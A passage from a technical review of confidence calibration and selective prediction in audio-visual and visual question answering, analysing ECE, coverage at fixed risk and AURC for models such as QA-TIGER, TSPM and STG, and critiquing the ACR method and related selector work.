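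The same thing would happen to a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster. If we look only at dry days, every forecast of an 80% chance of rain appears badly overconfident.

Better evidence does not remove the problem. Suppose the model uses a sound cue that points to the correct answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is, and combines it correctly with the 80/20 prior. The results for 1,000 questions are as follows.

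| Cue | Model's answer | Confidence | Correct answer is "yes" (head) | Correct answer is "no" (tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to "yes" | "yes" | 97.3% | 720 | 20 |
| Points to "no" | "no" | 69.2% | 80 | 180 |

The model is right on 90% of the head and 90% of the tail. Each of its two confidence levels equals the accuracy of the answers given at that level, 97.3% (720 of 740) and 69.2% (180 of 260), so its overall ECE is zero. But the ECE is 9.4% on the head alone (0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692) and 37.4% on the tail alone (0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973).

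This model is underconfident on rare answers, whereas the previous one was overconfident. Its average confidence on the tail is 72%, well below its accuracy of 90%. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because it uses absolute gaps, so anyone who reports it for head and tail should also report average confidence and accuracy for each.

Computing ECE separately for head and tail answers shows how misleading a model's confidence would be if nearly all the questions it faced had rare answers. It can also show that one model makes fewer highly confident errors on those questions than another. But a high tail ECE does not by itself show that the model is badly calibrated for the mixture of questions it was trained on, nor does a difference between head and tail ECE show that rarity made its confidence less reliable.

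C@r and AURC have a related limitation when calculated on the tail. C@r uses a threshold chosen for tail questions alone, but a working system cannot apply a separate threshold to these questions because it would need to know the answers to identify them. It is more realistic to choose one threshold for all questions and then report coverage and risk separately for the head and tail.

### Grouping by what the model can know

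To test calibration, it is better to group questions by something known before the correct answer is. A model that is calibrated for each input is also calibrated within any group defined by the input or the model's output. A gap between confidence and accuracy in such a group therefore shows miscalibration, unless it comes from sampling error or binning.

Question type is one suitable way to group examples. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on equal numbers of counting and existential questions, but is right on 65% of the first and 95% of the second. The overall ECE is zero, while the ECE for each type is 15%. Kamath and colleagues point out that when a model is miscalibrated on some examples but not others, its confidence scores also rank the examples poorly. Here, the selector would treat the two types alike, although it should accept the existential questions first.

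Predictions can also be grouped by the answer the model gives. Fisch and colleagues mention calibration by predicted class and by subgroup among the stricter definitions in use. In the example with the sound cue, confidence and accuracy are both 97.3% for "yes" answers and both 69.2% for "no" answers, so this grouping correctly shows no miscalibration. If the same model were tested on a balanced set, its "yes" and "no" answers would each be right 90% of the time. Grouping by predicted answer would then show the overconfidence in "yes" and underconfidence in "no" expected from Bayes' rule.

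This grouping shows how far one can trust the model when it gives a rare answer such as "nine". It does not show how many groups of nine players the model counted as two, since those errors appear under "two", so tail accuracy is still needed. The model will also predict some answers too rarely for a reliable estimate, so one may need to combine answers into predicted-common and predicted-rare groups within each question type.

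### Abstention and unequal accuracy

Declining to answer uncertain questions can lower the overall error rate but make accuracy less equal between groups. Rabanser and Papernot warn that a selective classifier may abstain disproportionately on some groups. They cite *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), which found that abstention can widen existing differences in accuracy.

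The model with the sound cue is an extreme example of this when the groups are head and tail. Without abstention, it is 90% accurate on both. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it answers 740 of the 1,000 questions, all with "yes". Risk falls from 10% to 2.7%, but accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 100% for the head and falls to zero for the tail.

The model abstains on 180 of the 200 tail questions and gets the remaining 20 wrong. This is the best ranking possible with the available cue, so the gap comes from the skewed prior, which makes "yes" a safer answer than "no", rather than from poor calibration. A system can therefore have a low overall risk even if it never correctly gives the rare answer.

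## Confidence measured on head, tail, balanced and biased questions

Tran and colleagues measured the confidence of three AVQA models on the original MUSIC-AVQA, the head and tail of MUSIC-AVQA-R, and the balanced and biased versions of v2.0. The v2.0 results fit the prediction from Bayes' rule that a model trained on skewed answers becomes overconfident when the skew disappears. The head and tail results are harder to interpret because the questions are both reworded and grouped by correct answer.

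### Which questions the models and selectors saw

The three models are QA-TIGER, TSPM and STG. Tran and colleagues retrained them with the original code and came within 0.3 points of the published accuracies. They then froze each model, so a selector could change which questions the model answered but not its answers. They compared MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, vector scaling and Doctor with their own method, Adaptive Confidence Refinement (ACR).

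| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| MUSIC-AVQA training split | Train the answering model |
| Validation split, about 4,600 questions | Check the answering model and train the selectors |
| 20% of the test split | Check the selectors |
| 80% of the test split, about 7,300 questions | Final results |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R, all 211,572 questions | Final results for the same models, without further training |

They divided v2.0 in the same way. A selector needs questions that the answering model was not trained on, because a model makes unusually few errors on its training questions.

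The official training and test splits share most of their videos, so these results mainly describe confidence on familiar clips. The paper states that its splits share no videos, which may be true of its 20/80 division of the test split. MUSIC-AVQA-R also contains rephrased versions of the test questions that were used only to check the selectors, so this overlap probably matters little.

### Coverage and calibration on the original test

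The table shows the results with MSP as the confidence score. The accuracies are calculated from the coverage of a perfect selector, which the paper reports for every test.

| Model | Accuracy | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | 77.3% | 14.29% | 41.53% | 60.47% | 91.83% | 8.67% | 8.83% |
| TSPM | 76.1% | 8.82% | 30.04% | 49.21% | 87.60% | 10.40% | 4.63% |
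| STG | 70.4% | 1.71% | 8.00% | 24.03% | 65.59% | 16.05% | 6.23% |

Tran and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are also more reliable. This holds for coverage and AURC, but not for calibration, since QA-TIGER is the most accurate of the three models and has the highest ECE.

TSPM's miscalibration is mostly overconfidence. Its average confidence is 83.8% on correct answers and 68.1% on wrong ones. Weighted by the share of correct and wrong answers, these average about 80%, four percentage points above its accuracy.

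The usual confidence scores rank QA-TIGER's answers about equally well, with AURCs between 8.65% and 8.69%, but their coverage at 1% risk varies more. Monte Carlo dropout covers 16.81% of questions and MSP covers 14.29%, although dropout's AURC is slightly worse. MSP therefore accepts about 1,040 answers with at most 10 errors, and dropout accepts about 1,230 with at most 12. Moving two or three errors near the top of the ranking can thus change the number of questions answered by nearly 200.

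### Coverage on common and rare answers

The next table gives the results for the head and the tail of MUSIC-AVQA-R, again with MSP.

| Model | Group | Accuracy | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | head | 67.7% | 6.04% | 18.55% | 34.25% | 63.56% | 15.43% | 14.25% |
| QA-TIGER | tail | 68.2% | 0.23% | 13.48% | 25.96% | 59.06% | 16.87% | 14.16% |
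| TSPM | head | 68.1% | 0.80% | 11.51% | 28.07% | 65.33% | 16.00% | 5.46% |
| TSPM | tail | 65.9% | 1.97% | 14.22% | 23.49% | 55.37% | 17.95% | 8.31% |
| STG | head | 62.8% | 0.10% | 0.29% | 14.13% | 44.88% | 21.35% | 5.92% |
| STG | tail | 50.8% | 0.50% | 1.48% | 2.94% | 7.00% | 36.53% | 6.59% |

These accuracies differ somewhat from the averages calculated earlier from other papers. For instance, STG scores about eight points higher on head questions here than in the run Ma and colleagues published. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between head and tail are uncertain.

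All three models lose much more coverage on MUSIC-AVQA-R than their lower accuracy requires. For QA-TIGER at 10% risk, a perfect selector could answer 85.9% of the original questions and about 75% of either the head or tail questions in MUSIC-AVQA-R. This maximum coverage drops by only about 10 points, but actual coverage drops by 26 points on the head questions and 35 on the tail questions.

At 1% risk, QA-TIGER can answer far more of the head questions than of the tail questions, although its accuracy is nearly the same on both. TSPM and STG can answer more of the tail than of the head. QA-TIGER is the most accurate of the three models on the tail but has the lowest coverage there at this risk.

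Repeated questions make these small percentages especially unstable. The tail has about 74,000 to 87,000 questions, depending on which published scores one uses to estimate its size, so QA-TIGER's 0.23% is only 170 to 200 answers. Each original question has about 23 versions, so those answers may come from a handful of originals.

Suppose a model misreads one clip and gives the same wrong answer to all 23 versions of a question with very high confidence. To bring its error rate down to 1%, it would have to answer 2,300 questions in total, about 3% of the tail, with no other mistakes. If another such group of errors comes earlier in the confidence ranking, coverage at 1% risk stays close to zero. One original question can therefore account for the difference between a coverage of 0.2% and one of 3%.

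The results are more consistent at risks of 10% and 20%, where all three models cover more of the head than of the tail. AURC is also lower on the head. To allow for differences in accuracy, each AURC can be compared with the model's error rate, which is the AURC from ranking answers at random, and with the lowest possible AURC, which a perfect selector would achieve. The table shows how much of the gap between these two values MSP closes.

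| Model | Original test | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | 71% | 64% | 57% |
| TSPM | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| STG | 55% | 54% | 37% |

MSP therefore ranks answers less well on the tail for every model. But an ideal confidence score could show the same pattern. In the previous section's sound-cue example, every error on the tail gets higher confidence than every correct answer, so coverage at 1% risk is zero on the tail and 90% on the head. Poorer ranking on rare answers may therefore reflect sensible use of a prior rather than a faulty confidence score.

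### New wording or rare answers?

QA-TIGER's ECE rises from 8.83% on the original test to 14.25% on the head and 14.16% on the tail. Both groups contain reworded questions but only the tail has rare answers, so these values suggest that the rewording raised the ECE, rather than the rarity of the answers.

Some of QA-TIGER's increase in ECE could, however, come from splitting the questions by their correct answer. As in the example with the sound cue, such a split can raise the ECE of both groups even when the wording stays the same. Tran and colleagues did not split the original test this way, nor do they report the ECE of MUSIC-AVQA-R as a whole.

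TSPM also shows that new wording doesn't have to make a model much more overconfident. According to the supplement to *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering*, QA-TIGER and TSPM reach their published accuracies with the same CLIP network for pictures and text. Yet TSPM's ECE rises only from 4.63% on the original test to 5.46% on the head, while its accuracy falls by eight points. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it is at most 73.6% on the head, compared with about 80% on the original test. TSPM's confidence therefore fell nearly as much as its accuracy. TSPM is also the only one of the three models whose calibration clearly differs between common and rare answers, with an ECE almost three points higher on the tail than on the head.

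STG's confidence also falls where its accuracy does. By the same limit, its average confidence is between 64% and 77% on the original test and between 44% and 57% on the tail, a drop of at least 6.7 points. Its ECE hardly changes, but it can answer only 7% of tail questions at 20% risk, because lower overall confidence doesn't help a selector if right and wrong answers have similar scores.

QA-TIGER loses as much calibration on head questions as on tail questions, so the wording is the more likely cause of most of the loss. Computing confidence on the original wording of the same questions could confirm this. Grouping the questions by the model's answer instead of the correct answer would then show whether the model is overconfident when it gives a common answer.

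### When the skew in the training data disappears

The v2.0 tests avoid both problems. Both versions use the same question templates, and ECE is calculated over each whole test, so sorting questions between the tests doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each cell below gives the result using MSP on the balanced test, then on the biased one.

| Model | Training set | Accuracy | AURC | ECE |
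|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER | biased | 74.3% / 77.6% | 11.51% / 9.17% | 13.58% / 11.16% |
| QA-TIGER | balanced | 75.9% / 76.2% | 9.84% / 9.89% | 13.79% / 13.72% |
| TSPM | biased | 68.1% / 71.6% | 18.10% / 14.20% | 9.49% / 6.90% |
| TSPM | balanced | 70.4% / 71.2% | 15.05% / 14.97% | 5.60% / 5.18% |
| STG | biased | 65.7% / 70.1% | 19.80% / 14.78% | 11.03% / 7.51% |
| STG | balanced | 68.6% / 69.1% | 16.25% / 16.00% | 6.62% / 6.31% |

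After biased training, ECE is 2.4 to 3.5 points higher on the balanced test than on the biased one, but after balanced training the difference is at most 0.4 points. All three models show this pattern, as expected if they had learned the prior and applied it to data where it no longer holds. Harder videos in the balanced test cannot explain much of the increase, because they would also have raised ECE there after balanced training.

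ECE rises by about three quarters as much as accuracy falls. If each model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. QA-TIGER's average confidence would then be 88.8% on the biased test and 87.9% on the balanced one, a fall of 0.9 points, while its accuracy falls by 3.3 points. The figures for TSPM and STG are very similar, so all three models are almost as confident on the balanced test even though they give more wrong answers.

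The effect is concentrated in the roughly 1,700 questions that only the balanced test contains. If we apply the earlier subtraction to both confidence and accuracy, QA-TIGER has about 83% confidence and 57% accuracy on these questions after biased training, compared with 89% and 74% after balanced training. These values are rough, and the correct answers partly determine which questions are in this group, so the ECE on the whole balanced test is better evidence of miscalibration.

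Balanced training does not guarantee good calibration either. After balanced training, QA-TIGER is about equally miscalibrated on both tests, with ECEs of 13.79% and 13.72%. Its biased-trained version does better on the biased test, at 11.16%. For TSPM and STG, balanced training lowers ECE on both tests. Tran and colleagues don't investigate why QA-TIGER differs.

Its coverage at 1% risk is also very low after balanced training, at 2.38% on the balanced test, compared with 14.29% on the original dataset. Accuracy differs by less than two points between the two and AURC by just over one, which is another sign that coverage is unstable at such a low risk.

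### How ACR adjusts confidence

Unlike the usual scores, ACR uses the model's internal representation of the question, sound and pictures. This representation is a list of 512 numbers from just before the final answer layer. ACR feeds it, along with the 42 answer scores, into two small networks, or heads, each with three layers.

The Residual Risk Head produces a second estimate of whether the answer is correct, C_R. The Confidence Gating Head produces a weight α between 0 and 1 that determines how much the final score relies on MSP:

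ACR confidence = α × MSP + (1 − α) × C_R.

For example, if the MSP is 0.9, the second estimate is 0.3 and the weight is 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. All three quantities can differ from question to question.

Training uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. It moves the weight towards the lower of the two estimates when the answer is wrong and towards the higher one when it is right. The average weight on MSP stays high in the settings that Tran and colleagues plot, at 0.86 to 0.93 for QA-TIGER and 0.83 to 0.87 for TSPM.

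The heads add about 3% to the size of QA-TIGER and almost nothing to its running time. But they have about 1.2 million parameters, and the validation split has only about 4,600 labels, roughly 1,000 of them for wrong answers. Larger heads did not help. AURC on the original test is 8.41% with three layers, 8.47% with four, and 8.93% with a single linear layer, which is worse than MSP alone.

### Gains in coverage and calibration

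The table compares MSP with ACR for QA-TIGER. For v2.0, it names the training set, then the test set.

| Test | C@1% | C@10% | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.29% → 17.21% | 60.47% → 61.39% | 8.67% → 8.41% | 8.83% → 4.88% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R, head | 6.04% → 6.11% | 34.25% → 36.16% | 15.43% → 15.17% | 14.25% → 10.86% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R, tail | 0.23% → 6.46% | 25.96% → 28.03% | 16.87% → 16.36% | 14.16% → 9.90% |
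| v2.0, balanced / balanced | 2.38% → 10.64% | 56.75% → 58.63% | 9.84% → 9.23% | 13.79% → 3.52% |
| v2.0, balanced / biased | 1.45% → 8.88% | 57.02% → 57.59% | 9.89% → 9.23% | 13.72% → 2.99% |
| v2.0, biased / balanced | 3.63% → 3.88% | 46.67% → 47.23% | 11.51% → 11.30% | 13.58% → 7.56% |
| v2.0, biased / biased | 5.55% → 12.55% | 58.94% → 59.58% | 9.17% → 8.80% | 11.16% → 2.78% |

The most striking change is on the tail, where coverage at 1% risk rises from 0.23% to 6.46%, or from fewer than 200 accepted answers to about 5,000. But 5,000 answers allow only about 50 errors, and misreading just two original questions in all their versions would produce roughly that many. AURC changes by half a point, which suggests a much smaller improvement across the whole ranking.

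AURC improves in all 21 combinations of model, training set and test, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Tran and colleagues report averages over five random seeds only for TSPM on the original test, though they write that the other two models were similarly stable. ACR lowered TSPM's AURC from 10.46% to 9.74%, with standard deviations of about 0.05 points, and raised its coverage at 5% risk from 31.06% to 35.53%. Both gains are far larger than the variation between runs. Coverage at 1% risk rose from 8.60% to 8.92%, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.48 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

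The paper's claim that ACR is better on every measure is slightly too strong. After biased training, ACR lowers QA-TIGER's coverage at 20% risk from 82.22% to 81.52% on the balanced test and from 93.15% to 92.34% on the biased one. ACR appears to help mainly at lower risks.

ACR affects calibration more than ranking. For TSPM on the original test, it lowers average confidence from about 80% to 76%, which matches the model's accuracy. Tran and colleagues also point out that a threshold of 0.6 rejects about half of TSPM's wrong answers with ACR and only 36% with MSP. However, ACR also rejects more correct answers, 16% instead of 10%. ACR scores are generally lower, so the same threshold leaves fewer questions answered, and the comparison is weak evidence of which score ranks them better.

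ACR improves calibration less on shifted questions. For QA-TIGER after balanced training, it reduces ECE by about three quarters on both v2.0 tests, but by only 24% on the head of MUSIC-AVQA-R and 30% on the tail. ACR was trained on questions in their original wording, so its correction may not suit rephrased ones. After biased training, it reduces ECE by 75% on the biased test and 44% on the balanced one. A selector trained on skewed validation data would produce this difference, but the paper does not specify whether the validation data for these runs were skewed.

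#### Extra data and simpler alternatives

ACR learns from validation labels that MSP does not use. To control for this, Tran and colleagues also trained QA-TIGER on the validation data and kept MSP as the confidence score. Coverage at 1% risk rose from 14.29% to 15.41%, and AURC fell from 8.67% to 8.56%. ACR does better on both measures, but the extra training data alone accounts for about 40% of its gain.

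A fixed weight also achieves much of the gain in ranking. Setting α to 0.8 for all questions gives an AURC of 8.46%, compared with 8.41% when the weight varies by question. This difference is no larger than the standard deviation across TSPM's runs. Varying the weight has a clearer effect on ECE, which is 6.79% with the fixed weight and 4.88% with the varying weight.

Adding a trained selector does not always help. Whitehead and colleagues' selector, designed for photographs, gives QA-TIGER a coverage of 12.27% at 1% risk and an AURC of 9.02%, both worse than MSP. SelectiveNet, which trains the answering model and selector together, has an even worse AURC of 9.92%. Tran and colleagues attribute the photograph selector's poor result to the difficulty of combining sound, pictures and text. The small number of labelled errors may also be a reason, but Tran and colleagues do not test how the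 selectors improve with more data.

#### Which inputs matter

Tran and colleagues also varied the information that the two heads receive. AURC is 8.96% with only the answer scores and 8.75% with only the combined representation, both worse than MSP. With both inputs, it is 8.41%. Heads that receive only the question reach 8.85%, better than the 9.17% for heads that receive only the pictures, so how likely QA-TIGER is to be wrong seems to depend a good deal on the kind of question.

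When the heads also receive the separate audio, video and question representations, the reported coverage falls to 14.29%, 41.53%, 60.47% and 91.83% at the four risk levels. The paper attributes this drop to misalignment between the sources. But all four numbers match MSP's on the same test, while the AURC and ECE differ. Someone probably copied the coverage numbers from the wrong row, so they are poor evidence that more inputs reduce coverage.

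### Does the theory explain the gains?

Tran and colleagues offer two mathematical arguments for combining MSP with another estimate. In one, they conclude that training a flexible enough gating head makes ACR equal to the true probability of a correct answer for practically every input. This cannot be true in general, because ACR is a weighted average of the two estimates, so it always lies between them. If MSP is 0.9, the other estimate is 0.7 and the true probability is 0.5, no weight between 0 and 1 gives the right result.

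A sufficiently flexible Residual Risk Head could learn the true probability itself. The best weight on MSP would then be zero, making the combination unnecessary. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer ACR over a single trained selector.

For QA-TIGER on v2.0, the Residual Risk Head almost certainly outputs values close to zero for nearly every question after biased training. A head that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1 on each correct answer and 0 on each wrong one, so its mean squared error equals the model's accuracy. The paper reports errors of 0.7433 on the balanced test and 0.7763 on the biased one, which match QA-TIGER's accuracies of 74.33% and 77.63%. After balanced training, the errors of 0.7513 and 0.7535 are also close to the accuracies of 75.9% and 76.2%.

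In these runs, the second estimate contributes almost nothing, so ACR reduces to α × MSP. It can lower a model's confidence but never raise it. This suits a model as overconfident as QA-TIGER, but it could not help with a correct rare answer whose confidence is too low. Any improvement in ranking must come from the gating head.

On the original test, the Residual Risk Head does not behave this way. Its error of 0.4517 is well below the accuracy of 77.3%, though a constant score equal to the accuracy would have an error of only about 0.18. The head alone is worse than such a constant in all 21 combinations. It can still be useful, because training optimizes only the combined score. Tran and colleagues found that removing it raises AURC from 8.41% to 8.61%, and removing the gating head raises it to 8.72%.

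The other argument, which concerns a fixed weight, correctly shows that some fixed combination of two estimates has a lower squared error than either one if their errors overlap little enough. All 21 combinations meet this condition. The paper then infers that the combination also ranks answers better, but this step is invalid, as the previous section showed.

QA-TIGER provides a real counterexample. When the model with biased training is tested on the balanced set, the paper's formula gives a best fixed weight of about 0.83, which lowers the squared error from 0.191 to 0.168. Because the second estimate is close to zero, applying this weight amounts to multiplying every MSP by 0.83. Confidence falls by about 17% for every question, but the order of the questions stays the same, so coverage at any risk and AURC would not change even though squared error falls by 12%.

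### Thresholds chosen before the test

The coverage figures above use the best threshold for each set of test answers. Tran and colleagues also tested QA-TIGER with thresholds chosen on validation questions, both on the original dataset and on v2.0 with balanced training and the biased test.

The actual error rate differed from the target by at most 0.39 percentage points and was usually above it. With MSP on the original dataset, for example, the error rate was 1.19% for a target of 1%. That is only about two extra errors among 1,050 answers, but it exceeds the permitted rate by about a fifth. ACR came closer in that case, at 0.94%.

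Both cases involve little shift in answer frequency or calibration. When trained on balanced data, QA-TIGER has almost the same ECE on the two v2.0 tests, so a threshold that suits one should also suit the other. A harder test would apply the model trained on biased data to balanced questions, where its accuracy falls but its confidence barely changes. Its error rate would probably exceed the target by much more.

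Tran and colleagues did not test fixed thresholds on MUSIC-AVQA-R either, so it is unknown how often QA-TIGER would be wrong on common or rare rephrased questions if the threshold were chosen on the original wording.

### Replication and other work from 2026

A search found no independent replication of these measurements. Tran and colleagues published the work as a preprint in February 2026 and promised to release the code and trained models once a venue accepted it. Anyone rebuilding ACR from the paper alone would have to resolve some contradictions. The printed loss function has the wrong sign in the term for wrong answers, so it would reward high confidence in them. The step-by-step algorithm gives the two heads only the combined representation, whereas the text and the experiments also give them the answer scores.

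Two anomalies in the published results need checking because they make comparisons between Doctor and ACR less certain, though they don't affect the MSP results above. All twelve results for Doctor with STG on MUSIC-AVQA-R are identical to those for Doctor with QA-TIGER, which is almost certainly a copying error. Doctor with TSPM has an ECE of 4.35% on the original test in the main results, but averages 2.19% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

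In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a multimodal language model to rely less on pictures when they conflict with the sound. A separate audio-language model supplies reasoning based on sound alone, and a second stage of training reduces the model's uncertainty about its final answer. They report accuracy gains of 10 to 30% over the untrained model on audio-visual questions and tests of hallucination. Even with higher accuracy, a model trained to be less uncertain could become overconfident if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

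*Confidence-Aware Incremental Multimodal QA with Early Exit Reasoning* covers image questions in which clues arrive one at a time, as in a quiz. After each clue, the system estimates its confidence and either answers or waits for the next one. When more evidence is coming, the system can wait instead of abstaining. A similar system for video questions could process more of the soundtrack before answering, but this would help only if the unprocessed part contained the missing evidence.

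## Confidence under other kinds of shift

The audio-visual tests change how common each answer is or how the questions are worded. Other experiments change where the questions come from, how hard they are, or how much of a video the model receives. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on shifted data, distinguishes two cases. In one, the test data comes from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. In the other, the sources are the same but their proportions differ.

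The balanced test of MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 is close to the second case, because it changes the frequencies of answers that also occur in training. Most of the experiments below are closer to the first case. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can be robust to one kind of shift and not to another, so results for text and photographs can support the audio-visual results but can't replace them.

### Text questions from mixed sources

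Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on mixtures of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. These other datasets include questions about news articles and web search results. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

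BERT's softmax confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high for its accuracy on them. At a confidence of 0.6, its answers were correct about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A selector that applies the same confidence threshold to both groups therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions and rejects too many familiar ones.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained one version only on SQuAD questions and another on SQuAD questions plus questions from a third dataset that was not in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of datasets.

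| Confidence score | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with a third dataset and dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |

The calibrator achieved about 70% of its gain at 20% risk without any unfamiliar data. Averaging 30 dropout runs did slightly better than the basic calibrator and needed no extra labels.

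The calibrator's advantage almost vanished when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from another dataset. A mixture therefore specifically tests whether a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of a correct answer for questions from different sources.

This matters for the audio-visual results because Tran and colleagues calculated coverage separately for the original questions, the rephrased head and the rephrased tail. Real users would ask questions in both familiar and unfamiliar wording. QA-TIGER is less well calibrated on the rephrased questions, so the same confidence probably corresponds to different accuracies on original and rephrased questions. If so, coverage on a mixture would be lower than the separate results suggest.

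BERT appeared more overconfident than it was because some acceptable answers were marked wrong. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers that were marked wrong but had received high confidence from the calibrator. In 62 of them, BERT had given a valid alternative to the reference answer or a slightly longer or shorter phrase. Strict marking could also inflate the calibration error of generative models on audio-visual questions.

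### Abstention on questions about photographs

Whitehead and colleagues introduced abstention to visual question answering (VQA) in 2022, using only familiar data. They trained selectors for four VQA models on 86,000 questions that the models had not seen, then tested the selectors on another 106,000. The table gives coverage at 1% risk.

| Model | Accuracy | MSP | Vector scaling | Trained selector | Perfect selector |
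|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.84% | 6.22% | 8.30% | 60.27% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.49% | 8.81% | 11.26% | 63.00% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.85% | 9.72% | 10.67% | 63.96% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.83% | 12.43% | 15.66% | 65.71% |

The selector more than doubled CLIP-ViL's coverage, but coverage was still 50 points below the maximum. Vector scaling alone achieved over 60% of the selector's gain. At 20% risk, the selector raised CLIP-ViL's coverage only from 82.30% to 82.74%. Higher accuracy did not guarantee higher coverage. CLIP-ViL is 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with MSP it could answer slightly fewer questions at 1% risk.

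Whitehead and colleagues tested which inputs the selector needs by training versions for CLIP-ViL with only some of them. The AURC was 14.06% with only the question, 24.91% with only the picture, and 10.43% with all inputs. A random ranking would give about 30%, so the question alone was enough for most of the improvement over random ranking. Tran and colleagues also found that the question was a better guide to likely errors than the pictures for QA-TIGER.

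At 1% risk, however, the question-only selector covered just 0.02% of the questions. The kind of question indicates which answers are usually right, but a selector also needs the picture and the answer to find those that are almost certainly right.

The same type of selector lowered QA-TIGER's coverage on MUSIC-AVQA, where it had only about 4,600 training questions instead of 86,000.

### Adversarial questions and peer models

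In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) added a distribution shift to this design by mixing ordinary VQA v2 questions with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to make VQA models fail. Both datasets use the same collection of photographs, so the shift is in the questions and how they relate to the pictures.

They also changed how the selector learns. CLIP-ViL answers 87% of its training questions correctly and 71% of new ones, so a selector trained on the same questions would get too few examples of errors. Holding back some questions for the selector solves this but leaves fewer for training the answering model.

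Their method, Learning from Your Peers, avoids the trade-off in four steps:

1. Divide the training questions into ten parts that share no photographs.
2. Train ten "peer" models, each on nine of the parts, and let each one answer the part it has not seen.
3. Mark every peer's answers against the human ones.
4. Train the final model on all ten parts, then train its selector to predict the peers' marks.

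The selector therefore learns which questions a similar model gets wrong when that model has not seen them before. The method does not use agreement between the peers, because only one peer answers each question.

The next table shows coverage at 1% risk on ordinary questions and on a mixture with 10% AdVQA questions. OFA is a generative model that the researchers restricted to a fixed list of answers.

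| Model | MSP | Selector with held-back questions | Selector with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 5.54% → 2.60% | 15.79% → 12.69% | 18.40% → 15.22% |
| OFA-Base | 14.88% → 1.74% | 23.78% → 18.32% | 27.71% → 21.58% |
| OFA-Large | 16.31% → 1.30% | 30.86% → 23.53% | 32.92% → 25.38% |

With MSP, OFA-Large loses almost all its coverage at 1% risk, even though its accuracy falls only from 77.8% to 74.8%. The mixture has 50,000 questions, so at 16% coverage the model would answer about 8,000, and only about 80 of those answers could be wrong. A few dozen confident errors on AdVQA questions are enough to exceed that limit. At 10% risk, coverage falls much less, from 75.27% to 65.95%. QA-TIGER's coverage on MUSIC-AVQA-R also falls by more than the drop in accuracy requires, and is especially fragile at 1% risk.

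Most of the recovery under the shift comes from having any trained selector. For OFA-Large, the ordinary selector reaches 23.53%, and using peers adds less than two points. On ordinary questions, the previous best result was 15.79% with CLIP-ViL, and Dancette and colleagues raise it to 18.40% with the same model. They write that their best result, 32.92%, doubles the previous best, but it comes from a different answering model.

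Peers help most when the answering model has memorised much of its training data. When the researchers trained CLIP-ViL's selector on the model's own training questions without peers, coverage was only 6.45%. OFA-Base memorises less, and its selector reached 26.64% coverage without peers and 27.71% with them. The method does not need ten peer models, since OFA-Base's coverage was still 27.64% with two.

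Peer training might suit MUSIC-AVQA, where labels for the selector are scarce. It would provide right-or-wrong labels for about 32,000 training questions, in addition to the 4,600 validation questions. The training set would have to be split by video, or each peer would answer questions about clips it had been trained on. The image results suggest that more labels help. Cutting the selector's data to 5%, somewhat under 30,000 questions, lowered OFA-Base's coverage from 27.71% to 22.62%. Even that 5% is about six times as many questions as the audio-visual selectors had.

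#### Thresholds and unfamiliar training data

Dancette and colleagues also tested whether thresholds still work after the shift, using effective reliability with a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer. They chose every threshold on ordinary questions. With MSP, OFA-Large scored 6.29 on other ordinary questions but −2.46 on the mixture, which is worse than the zero it would have scored by never answering. With the peer-trained selector, the score fell from 18.78 to 10.34.

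When two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, even the peer-trained selectors covered only about 10% of them at 5% risk, while MSP covered less than 2%. For OFA-Large, training the selector with peers was not always better than training it on held-back questions in mixtures with many AdVQA questions.

Adding other unfamiliar data to the selector's training did not help, unlike in the text experiments. When Dancette and colleagues added questions that require outside knowledge and questions from blind people about their own photographs, coverage at 1% risk on the 10% mixture fell from 19.00% to 18.48%. One possible reason is that a text calibrator can partly identify a new source by passage length, whereas AdVQA questions have no such obvious sign.

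### Variational training

A selector leaves the answering model as it is. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, instead changed how the answering model learns. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight in the network. Variational training learns a mean and a variance for each weight, which together define a probability distribution q over possible networks. It minimises

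λ × (average training loss of networks drawn from q) + KL(q, p),

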